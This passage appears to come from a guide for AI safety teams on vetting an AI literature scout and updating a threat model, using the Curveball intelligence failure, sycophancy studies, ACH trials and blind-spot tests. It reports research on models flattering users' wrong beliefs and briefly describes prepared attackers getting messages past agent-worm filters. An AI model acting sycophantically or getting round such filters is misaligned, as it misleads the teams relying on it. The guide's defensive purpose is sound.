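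The probability drops from 84% to 69% because the team doesn't know what the scout discarded. If only three papers on the defence existed and the scout forwarded all three, the probability would still be 84%. Suppose instead that the scout discarded two more papers and someone reads them. If both are critical, each multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, so the odds fall from 5.36 to 1.34 and the probability falls from 84% to 57%. If both are favourable, the probability rises from 84% to 94%. Two discarded papers can therefore matter a lot when they concern a defence the team relies on.

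The quality of the test matters more than the number of papers. Suppose a test by skilled attackers has a 60% chance of favouring the defence if it works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. One favourable result then multiplies the odds that the defence works by 6, which raises even odds to 86%, slightly higher than three ordinary papers would. A paper that only proposes the idea is probably about as likely to appear whether or not the defence works, so it should hardly change the team's belief.

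### How one source came to look like many

Intelligence analysts call it circular reporting when information from one source reaches them by several routes and so seems corroborated. The *Case Study* of Iraq published in 2005 by the WMD Commission, a US presidential commission, describes an unusually damaging example.

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied largely on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq made such weapons in mobile facilities. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and refused to give the Americans direct access to him. The US Defense Department's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001, without trying to check whether he was reliable.

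After the invasion, investigators found no mobile weapons programme. Travel records showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq when he claimed to have been working on one. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and concluded that he had made up his account.

Before the war, several things had seemed to support him.

| Apparent support for Curveball | Why it was weak |
|---|---|
| Three other people described mobile facilities | Each provided only one report. One later took it back, and US officials already knew that another was a fabricator |
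| Several intelligence services judged his reporting reliable at a meeting in 2001 | They were judging the same man's account |
| Evidence confirmed some of the locations he described | At most, this showed that he had been there |
| US contractors replicated his design and found that it worked | This showed that someone could build it, not that Iraq had |

The replica is like a paper in which another group builds the team's design. FAS's *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* calls the Commission's mention of the replica "cryptic", so it isn't clear what the contractors built or how they tested it.

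The agencies' estimate attributed the claim about mobile facilities to multiple sources, which hid how much it depended on one man, Curveball. A senior CIA officer who had heard doubts about him thought they were "no big deal", because he assumed other sources supported the claim. The WMD Commission also criticised the president's short daily briefings, in which frequent reports on one topic gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from the same source. A weekly digest can have the same effect if it covers a preprint in May, the conference version in July and a blog post about the same work in August.

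Curveball's story also survived because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile facilities used. Analysts discounted the images, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

Analysts made a similar mistake about aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies asked whether the tubes could be used to enrich uranium, which was possible. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in Iraq's conventional rockets. When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The Commission concluded that the analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved".

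The Commission didn't blame analysts for suspecting Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and hidden weapons programmes before. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgments. But a reasonable suspicion gradually became an assumption. According to the National Security Archive, a separate Senate inquiry found that the main public claim about Iraqi biological weapons, in Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, came largely from Curveball.

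Researchers usually name their data and methods, so a safety team can trace a claim more easily than those analysts could. But a scout may hide the connection between papers by summarising each one separately. It may also present a cited result as new, as one model often did with papers on infectious diseases.

### Models that favour the user's hypothesis

A language model may add its own bias, sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with a user's views even when those views are wrong. One likely cause is training on human preferences. *PARROT* (2025) describes an analysis of about 15,000 comparisons, in which an answer was about 6% more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's beliefs.

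*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites an experiment in which users stated a wrong belief in words like "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families agreed with the users 63.7% of the time on average.

A scout can mislead a team with true examples if it picks ones that fit what the team believes. Batista and Griffiths tested this kind of selection with 557 people. Each person saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another example from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples.

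| How the chatbot chose examples | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Someone who guessed "numbers that increase by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. The chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. In both cases, people became slightly more confident, and few found the rule. The random examples included sequences that didn't fit people's guesses, so people who saw them lost confidence and were five times as likely to find the rule. The gap between confirming and contradicting examples (8.4% versus 14.1%) could be due to chance.

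Batista and Griffiths also prove that this can happen to a perfectly rational person who wrongly assumes that the examples are unbiased. Suppose rules A and B are equally likely. Rule A produces red examples 80% of the time, and rule B produces blue ones 80% of the time. Half the users guess A, and the chatbot draws their examples from rule A. Most of them see red and become 80% sure of A. The other half guess B, mostly see blue, and become 80% sure of B. Almost everyone is now more confident, but the average belief in A is still 50%, whichever rule is true. If the chatbot had drawn its examples from the true rule, the average belief in that rule would have risen to 68%.

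Models make a similar mistake when they investigate a question themselves. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven model setups a similar puzzle and let them propose their own tests. With no special advice, every setup proposed more tests that fitted its current guess than tests that contradicted it, by a ratio of between 1.4 and 7 to 1. Setups that tried more contradicting tests generally solved more puzzles.

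Two instructions borrowed from psychology helped some of the models. The first was to build a test opposite to the last one in some respect. The second was to work out two rules at once, the hidden rule and its reverse. In the six setups that reasoned before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. In the other five, the first instruction raised the average from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%. A team should therefore test such an instruction on its own scout before relying on it.

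These studies used number puzzles rather than the task of choosing research papers, and Jhaveri and colleagues tested models that are now old. Models also sometimes agree for reasons other than flattery. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) examines how a model's tendency to conform depends on its own uncertainty. For a safety team, the reason matters less than whether a scout's judgment of a paper changes when the team states an opinion.

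### When agreement is real evidence

A team can also be too sceptical. If three independent groups test a defence and the team sees all the results, its confidence in the defence should rise from 50% to 84% in the example above. A team that dismisses those results as confirmation bias might spend months replacing a filter that works.

Research on pooled judgments supports taking independent views seriously. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, asked 50 UK intelligence analysts to estimate the probabilities of four possible answers to a problem. The researchers adjusted each analyst's estimates to add up to 100%, then averaged them across the group. This cut the average error by 61%, from 0.23 to 0.09.

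Part of that gain came from averaging itself, which reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount. The analysts' ranking of the possibilities was better evidence, because averaging more analysts brought it closer to the correct ranking, while averaging random answers didn't help. Most of the reduction in error came from the first few analysts, so a team may not need many independent results to benefit.

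It is hard to establish that concurrent results are independent. Groups with no authors in common may still use the same benchmark, build on the same earlier paper or ask the same chatbot for ideas. Agreement is the strongest evidence for a design when the groups used different attacks, models and data, because one mistake is then unlikely to explain all the results.

### Trials of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

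After the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failure on Iraq, a 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques for analysis. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer designed to reduce confirmation bias.

The analyst makes a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst then removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish the explanations, adds up only the negative ratings for each explanation, and chooses the one with the least evidence against it.

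Ignoring the positive ratings can produce odd results. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which one explanation has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the second higher because its only negative rating is −1 rather than −2, even though most of the evidence strongly supports the first.

The 50 analysts in the pooling study were also in a randomised trial of ACH. Half were trained in ACH and used it, while the others worked as they liked. All of them had to decide which of four tribes a captured man belonged to, based on the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, report that 36% of the ACH group chose the most likely tribe, compared with 33% of the others. With so few people, this difference is not evidence that ACH had an effect.

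ACH may even have done some harm. Only 3 of the 25 people in the ACH group took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 others. Only five in the ACH group followed the rule to count only inconsistent evidence, so the trial tested ACH as analysts use it in practice. People who used ACH were much better at judging which facts were useful, with a correlation of 0.68 between their ratings and the correct values, compared with 0.17 for the others, but this didn't make their conclusions more accurate.

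In a larger experiment, Karvetski and Mandel (*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, 2020) gave 227 people six cases with evidence of varying reliability. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) didn't make their probability judgments any more consistent either.

They also describe an earlier experiment that is especially relevant to circular reporting. People using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and they did so more when the overlap was made more obvious. So ACH probably would not have stopped a team from counting one benchmark three times.

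The most favourable result comes from a 2008 study that Dhami and colleagues review, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in those who had some. The study had only 24 participants, so neither result is reliable.

A team can skip the scoring and still ask which evidence separates the explanations. The invented table below does this for the message filter.

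| Evidence | If the filter stops prepared attackers | If it stops only unprepared ones |
|---|---|---|
| Another group built the same filter | Unsurprising | Unsurprising |
| Three papers report success against a fixed set of known attacks | Unsurprising | Unsurprising |
| Attackers who could test messages first got 41 of 60 past it | Surprising | Unsurprising |

The team would expect to see the evidence in the first two rows whether or not the filter stops prepared attackers. More papers of those kinds therefore can't settle that question, but one more test like the one in the last row could.

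### Four safeguards

The team should first write down what would count against its design, before it reads the new papers. An entry for the message filter might look like this:

- We will lower our confidence if prepared attackers get more than 20% of their messages past a similar filter.
- We will retest our own filter if anyone beats one built on the same model as ours.
- We will not raise our confidence because of a paper that only proposes or builds a filter.

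The date matters because otherwise people can excuse a bad result after they see it. Dhami and colleagues also recommend the "consider the opposite" method, which has reduced confirmation bias in experiments. For a favourable paper, the team would ask whether it would have trusted the same test if the filter had failed.

The team should search for failures with the same effort as for successes. People tend to phrase searches to fit their beliefs, so the team should decide in advance to give both searches the same number of queries and the same reading time. It can also reserve space in the digest for the strongest critical paper on each important defence. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* suggests that attack papers are often easier to publish than defence papers, so if a digest contains only favourable results about a popular defence, the scout may be discarding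 the unfavourable ones.

To check this, the team can give the scout 20 favourable and 20 critical papers on the same defence and count how many of each it passes on. If it passes on 18 favourable papers and 6 critical ones, its pass rates are the 90% and 30% in the worked example, although a sample this small leaves a wide margin of error.

As a further safeguard, the team can hide its design from the model that scores papers. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) describes how models tend to amplify the assumptions in a user's prompt, even misleading ones. The scout still needs to know the subject, but this can be described neutrally as "any method of checking messages between agents, and any test of such a method". A person can then compare the results with the team's design. If a model has to make the comparison, the prompt should present "our filter works" as a claim to investigate. *LLM-as-an-Investigator*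 (2026) takes this approach to technical faults, treating a user's unverified explanation as a possible cause but not as evidence.

The team can test the scorer by running the same papers under two prompts, one stating that the team uses message filters and believes they work, and the other that it has rejected them as useless. The scores for strength of evidence should be the same under both. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reversing the user's position in this way and measuring agreement separately from correctness. Consistent scores could still all be wrong, so the team also needs some papers whose strength of evidence a person has already judged.

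Finally, the team should trace what the papers have in common. The invented example below covers three papers that a digest might present as separate confirmations.

| | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test attacks | Benchmark W | Benchmark W | Benchmark W |
| Filter | Built by the authors | Paper A's code | Built by the authors |
| Authors | Group 1 | Group 2, with one author from Group 1 | Group 3 |
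| Prepared attackers? | No | No | No |

Paper C looks independent, but the first row shows that it isn't. The team should count these papers as about one result, and that result is weak because nobody who knew how the filters worked attacked them.

The team should keep this table with the entry for the defence, so that it can find every affected result if Benchmark W turns out to be faulty. In May 2002, US officials issued a notice that one of the sources who seemed to support Curveball was a fabricator. They didn't attach the notice to his original report, so analysts had to remember it. His claim was back in use by July, and it reached the October estimate and Powell's speech.

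A team can test its tracing by giving the scout a preprint, the conference version of the same paper and a blog post about it, all with different titles. If the digest counts them as three confirmations, the scout is itself creating circular reporting.

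## Updating the threat model and testing it for blind spots

Once someone has read a paper and checked its conditions, the team decides what to change in the threat model. It can add a threat, change the priority of a listed one, change a defence, or do nothing. The more harm a mistake would do, the more evidence the decision needs. An unnecessary entry wastes a few minutes at each review, whereas replacing a defence that works may leave the team less protected.

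| Decision | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Add a threat | A plausible route to harm that no entry covers, on a system the team runs or plans to run. One sound paper is enough for a provisional entry |
| Raise a priority | Signs that the attack is easier or more harmful than the entry assumes, or that the team's own exposure has grown |
| Lower a priority | At least two independent results, and a check of the team's own systems |
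| Change a defence | A test of the team's own version, with a temporary measure in the meantime if the risk is urgent |
| Do nothing | A stated reason, and a condition for looking again |

Companies set strict criteria for the broad risks in their public frameworks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable before the company tracks it. A working threat model needs looser criteria, because nobody may know yet how to measure a threat that appeared last month. The team can list such a threat provisionally, with a date by which somebody must confirm or remove it.

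Many changes to a threat model start outside the published literature. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's second Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic kept its rating for automated AI research at "low" but was less confident in it, because the best tests had become too easy for the models. A team should therefore record its confidence separately from its rating, so that it can track a change in confidence even when the rating stays the same.

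### The decision log

The log has one line for every paper that a person read, including those that changed nothing. The entries below are invented.

| Date | Evidence | Decision | Reason | Look again if | Found through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | A message filter stopped 19 of 60 prepared attackers | Raise the priority of worms; test our own filter | Customers can connect their own agents from March | The launch date moves | Profile |
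| 9 February | Users of a health chatbot stopped checking its advice | Add a provisional threat | No entry covers it, and our product answers health questions | No second source appears by August | Reserved place |
| 16 February | Another design for a message filter | Nothing | The researchers didn't attack it | Someone does | Profile |
| 23 February | Our own test: prepared attackers got 22 of 60 messages through | Change the defence: add a second check | The filter alone isn't enough for the March launch | The second check fails a test | Decision of 2 February |

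The reasons for leaving a threat model unchanged are the easiest to lose and the hardest to reconstruct. Under METR's template, a developer publishes the risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to publishing a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update.

Other people can also find mistakes in a published log. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated list of changes to its safety policy. In April, it clarified its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, after readers noticed that the wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. In May, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the threat it was worried about.

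The last column of the log shows how each piece of evidence reached the team. "Profile" means that the paper matched the team's description of its interests, and "reserved place" means that it came from a slot in the digest kept for papers outside that description. If most changes to the threat model come from reserved places or from colleagues, the description is probably too narrow.

### How a threat model can shrink

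A team usually bases its search terms and descriptions on the threats on its list. The scout then finds papers about those threats, and the team uses the papers to decide which threats deserve attention. This feedback loop can cause the team to overlook a threat even if the threat hasn't changed.

Suppose a team has ten threat categories and a weekly digest with 20 places for papers, two per category at first. At the end of every quarter, the scout redivides the places in proportion to how many papers the team accepted in each category. A category due less than half a place gets none.

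Readers accept 60% of the papers on three familiar threats, 45% on four fairly familiar ones, and 30% on three unfamiliar ones. The papers on unfamiliar threats may be just as good as the others, but perhaps nobody on the team knows enough biology to see why a paper on viruses matters.

In the first quarter, the team accepts an average of 1.2 papers per digest on each familiar threat, 0.9 on each fairly familiar one and 0.6 on each unfamiliar one. That makes nine in total, so each familiar threat gets 20 × 1.2/9, or about 2.7 places, in the next quarter. The table repeats this calculation.

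| Quarter | Places for each familiar threat | Places for each fairly familiar threat | Places for each unfamiliar threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 0 (due 0.49) |
| 10 | 6.7 | 0 (due 0.46) | 0 |

The unfamiliar threats disappear from the digest within a year, and by the tenth quarter it covers only three threats. A lost category can't return, even if fifty new papers on it are published, because only categories with accepted papers get places in the digest, and a category needs places to have papers accepted.

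Meanwhile, the share of the digest's papers that readers accept rises from 45% in the first quarter to 60% in the tenth, so a team that measures only precision would conclude that its scout is improving.

Small numbers make the loop less stable. If the digest were monthly, readers would see three papers a quarter from a category with one place. If readers accept 30% of papers, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that they accept none of the three, which would remove the category immediately.

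Few teams would use a rule this crude, but a scout that learns from which papers readers open can create the same loop less visibly. So can a team that drops keywords when they stop returning useful papers.

### What reserved places change

Suppose that, starting in the fourth quarter, the team fills four of the 20 places with papers drawn at random from all new AI safety research and divides the other 16 places by the old rule.

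If each of the ten categories supplies a tenth of those papers, each lost category gets 0.4 places a week, or about five papers a quarter. That is too few to regain a regular place at a 30% acceptance rate, but someone still sees the papers.

Suppose a new attack draws researchers to one of the lost categories, so that it supplies 30% of the papers, and readers accept 60% of those they see. The category gets 4 × 0.3, or 1.2, of the reserved places each week, and readers accept 0.72 papers from it. That is about 6.7% of the 10.8 papers they accept per digest, so the category gets 16 × 0.067, or about one, of the regular places in the next quarter, when it would still have none without the reserved places.

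When no category is unusually busy, the reserved places in this example slightly reduce the number of papers readers accept, from about 10.9 per digest to about 10.5.

A team could instead reserve one place in the digest for every listed category. That would protect coverage of known threats, but it would take up half the digest and do nothing to cover threats that aren't on the list.

Reserved places also have a blind spot, because a filter still decides which papers are about AI safety. The team can give one of the four places to a random discarded paper. But if 5% of discarded papers are relevant, the 13 shown in a quarter have only a 49% chance of including at least one. This is a useful addition to the discard sample test, which covers far more papers.

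### AI use and the range of topics in science

Something similar may be happening across science. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI.

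Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't and received 4.84 times more citations. They also began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers turned each paper into an embedding and calculated how widely the embeddings in random batches were spread. The median spread was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. It was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. The narrowing seemed to depend on which topics had plentiful data, and hardly at all on their popularity or funding.

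Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with one another. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds" around popular topics, where researchers sometimes do overlapping work without noticing.

The papers that cited a given AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than those that cited a paper without AI, so the narrowing didn't come from individual papers leading to narrower research. Similarly, a digest can cover too little even when every paper in it is a good choice.

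This is only indirect evidence about literature scouts. The study excluded computer science, where much AI safety research appears, and mostly covered AI used to analyse data rather than to choose what to read. It also couldn't establish that AI caused the differences, and the 4.63% contraction is modest.

*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) found more favourable results. Research using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, although the results depended heavily on how researchers used AI. This finding and the previous one can both be true, because this one concerns the novelty of individual papers rather than the range of a whole collection.

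The more immediate danger for safety teams is probably that several of them rely on the same digest. Their threat models would then share its gaps, so comparing them wouldn't reveal what every team had missed.

### Company commitments on unknown risks

AI companies' public frameworks contain little about finding risks outside their existing categories. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

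All twelve companies scored 10% or less on processes for identifying new kinds of risk, and nine scored 0%. A score of 10% means a minimal reference with almost no detail. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework went further and included a dedicated workstream for adding new categories of risk.

Companies did somewhat better on separate criteria for spotting new risks after release. Meta and Cohere each scored 50% for their internal processes, and Meta scored 75% for feeding new risks back into its risk assessments. But Meta's process starts only when a model could carry out a whole threat scenario. Stelling and colleagues warn that this may be too late for models that are less capable but still harmful.

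Cohere excluded the risks of AI autonomy and self-replication partly because studies of them were methodologically immature. Research on a new threat nearly always starts out that way, so weak evidence is a better reason to list a risk provisionally than to exclude it.

These scores describe documents, and a company may do more internally than it publishes or fail to do what it has promised. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The scores also measure whether a commitment exists, not how good the process behind it is. SaferAI also had a possible conflict of interest because it helped write the framework of G42, one of the twelve companies.

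At least three of the companies have published new documents since the versions that SaferAI scored:

- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists external research among its sources for identifying risks. The company adds that it continues to look for risks outside its four current areas, but the section on identifying risks doesn't explain how.
- OpenAI's new governance framework includes literature reviews, but as a source for analysing risks. For identifying them, it relies on internal research and signals, with feedback from outside experts and government agencies where appropriate.
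- Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company explains that the policy isn't meant to be comprehensive and focuses on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

The revisions by Google DeepMind and OpenAI make published research part of risk management, but they do not specify who reads it or what evidence would justify adding a new category. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes Google's update as an improvement that still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

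### Tests for blind spots

A team can look for blind spots with the tests below, starting with those that need only its own records. The costs are rough estimates for a small team.

| Test | What it can't detect | Cost | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant known papers | Threats that nobody involved knows about | Two hours | Monthly, and after any change of model or prompt |
| Replay a past month | Threats that nobody has recognised yet | One or two days | Twice a year |
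| Match threats against papers | Threats missing from both the list and the papers | Half a day | Quarterly |
| Compare with incident reports | Harms that haven't happened or that nobody reported | Half a day | Quarterly, and after a major incident |
| Open-ended red teaming | Harms that build up slowly or need many users | One or two weeks | Yearly, and before a major launch |
| Ask outside experts | Anything the experts also overlook | One day, plus fees | Yearly |

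### Planting known papers

One person adds ten relevant papers to the week's incoming feed without telling the readers, then checks how many reach the digest. For each missing paper, the scout's records should show whether the scout lost it during collection, relevance scoring or ranking. To test collection as well, the team has to check that the scout can find the papers at their original source.

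The papers should be recent or little known, since a language model may recognise a famous one from its training. A colleague from another team should choose about half of them, because the people who wrote the description would mostly choose papers that fit it.

Planted papers must not count when the scout divides up places in the digest, or the test will distort the loop it is meant to check.

One month's result is weak evidence, because a scout that passes all ten papers could still miss about a quarter of papers like them. If it passes all 120 papers over a year, the upper limit on its miss rate is 3/120, or 2.5%, by the rule of three. That figure holds only if the scout stays the same all year and the planted papers resemble the relevant papers it normally receives.

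### Replaying a past month

A replay tests whether the scout would have found a threat before the team took it seriously. The team picks a threat that is now on its list and finds an early paper that should have prompted the entry. It then restores the scout's settings from the month the paper came out and runs the scout on everything published at the time.

A current model can spoil the test because its training data may include later papers showing that the threat became important. The team should therefore use a model trained before the month in question. Models with downloadable weights are the easiest to keep. The team should also hide citations that the paper received after that month.

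In a hypothetical example, a team added agent worms to its threat model in May 2026 and later found a paper from March 2025 that had described the basic attack. The team's description at that time was "ways to make a chatbot produce harmful text". The scout kept papers that scored at least 6 out of 10 and forwarded the best 80 each month. The team then replayed March 2025, changing one setting at a time.

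| Settings | Relevance score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | Discarded |
| Cut-off lowered to 4 | 4 | Kept, but ranked 212th for 80 places |
| Description widened to "ways to make an AI system obey text from someone other than its user" | 8 | Ranked 19th and passed on |
| Original, with 16 of the 80 places reserved for random papers from a pool of 400 | 4 | A 4% chance of being passed on |

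The main problem was the description, so lowering the cut-off alone would only have made the list longer. This paper would probably have missed out on a reserved place too, since it had only a 4% chance of getting one. But if ten similar papers had appeared over the next six months, each with the same chance, the team would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one.

The wider description worked partly because the person who wrote it already knew about worms. Before adopting it, the team should try it on a different threat and on a month when nothing important appeared, to see how many irrelevant papers it lets through.

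The team should also replay some threats that it learned about from incidents or colleagues. If it replays only threats that the scout found, the scout will look better than it is.

### Matching threats against papers

Every quarter, the team compares the threats on its list with the papers in its log.

| | Relevant papers | No relevant papers |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | Review as usual | Search by hand to find out why |
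| Not on the list | Decide whether to add a threat | This test can't find it |

When the scout has found no papers on a listed threat for two quarters, someone should spend an hour looking for them without the scout. They may find papers that the scout discarded, or research in a place it doesn't search. If they find nothing, the threat should stay on the list, because researchers neglect some serious subjects. The entry can note that evidence will have to come from somewhere other than papers.

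Papers that match no threat are harder to collect, because a model that has to choose the closest entry will always choose one. The scout therefore needs a "no match" option. If three groups have published on the same unmatched subject, the team should decide what to do about it and log the reason, even if it decides to do nothing.

### Incidents, red teaming and outside experts

The remaining tests use evidence that didn't come through the scout. To test the threat model against incidents, the team lists the kinds of harm reported in the past year and checks how many were in the model before they happened. If there were eight kinds and six were logged before the incidents, the model covered 75% of them. Without dates in the log, a team could easily count a threat that it added after the incident.

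An incident can also show that a team's monitoring was too narrow. In August 2026, OpenAI revised its monitoring after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't monitored every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning runs in which its more capable models use tools. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

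In open-ended red teaming, testers try to make a system cause harm without working from a list of known threats. This can reveal a weakness before anyone publishes a paper about it. Stelling and colleagues point out that researchers have published methods for this, yet no company scored above 10% on using red-teaming findings to update its risk models. Testers should see the threat model only after they finish, or they will tend to look for the threats it already lists.

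Outside experts should write down the threats that worry them before they see the team's list. If they name 15 and the team has 12 of them, the team should log a decision on each of the other three. At least one expert should use different sources from the team, since people who read the same digest will probably overlook the same threats.

When one of these tests finds a missing threat, adding it to the list fixes only that gap, so the team should also record which step missed it, fix that step, and run the test again. If several threats were missed at the same step, for example because a description was outdated, the scout has probably missed others for the same reason.
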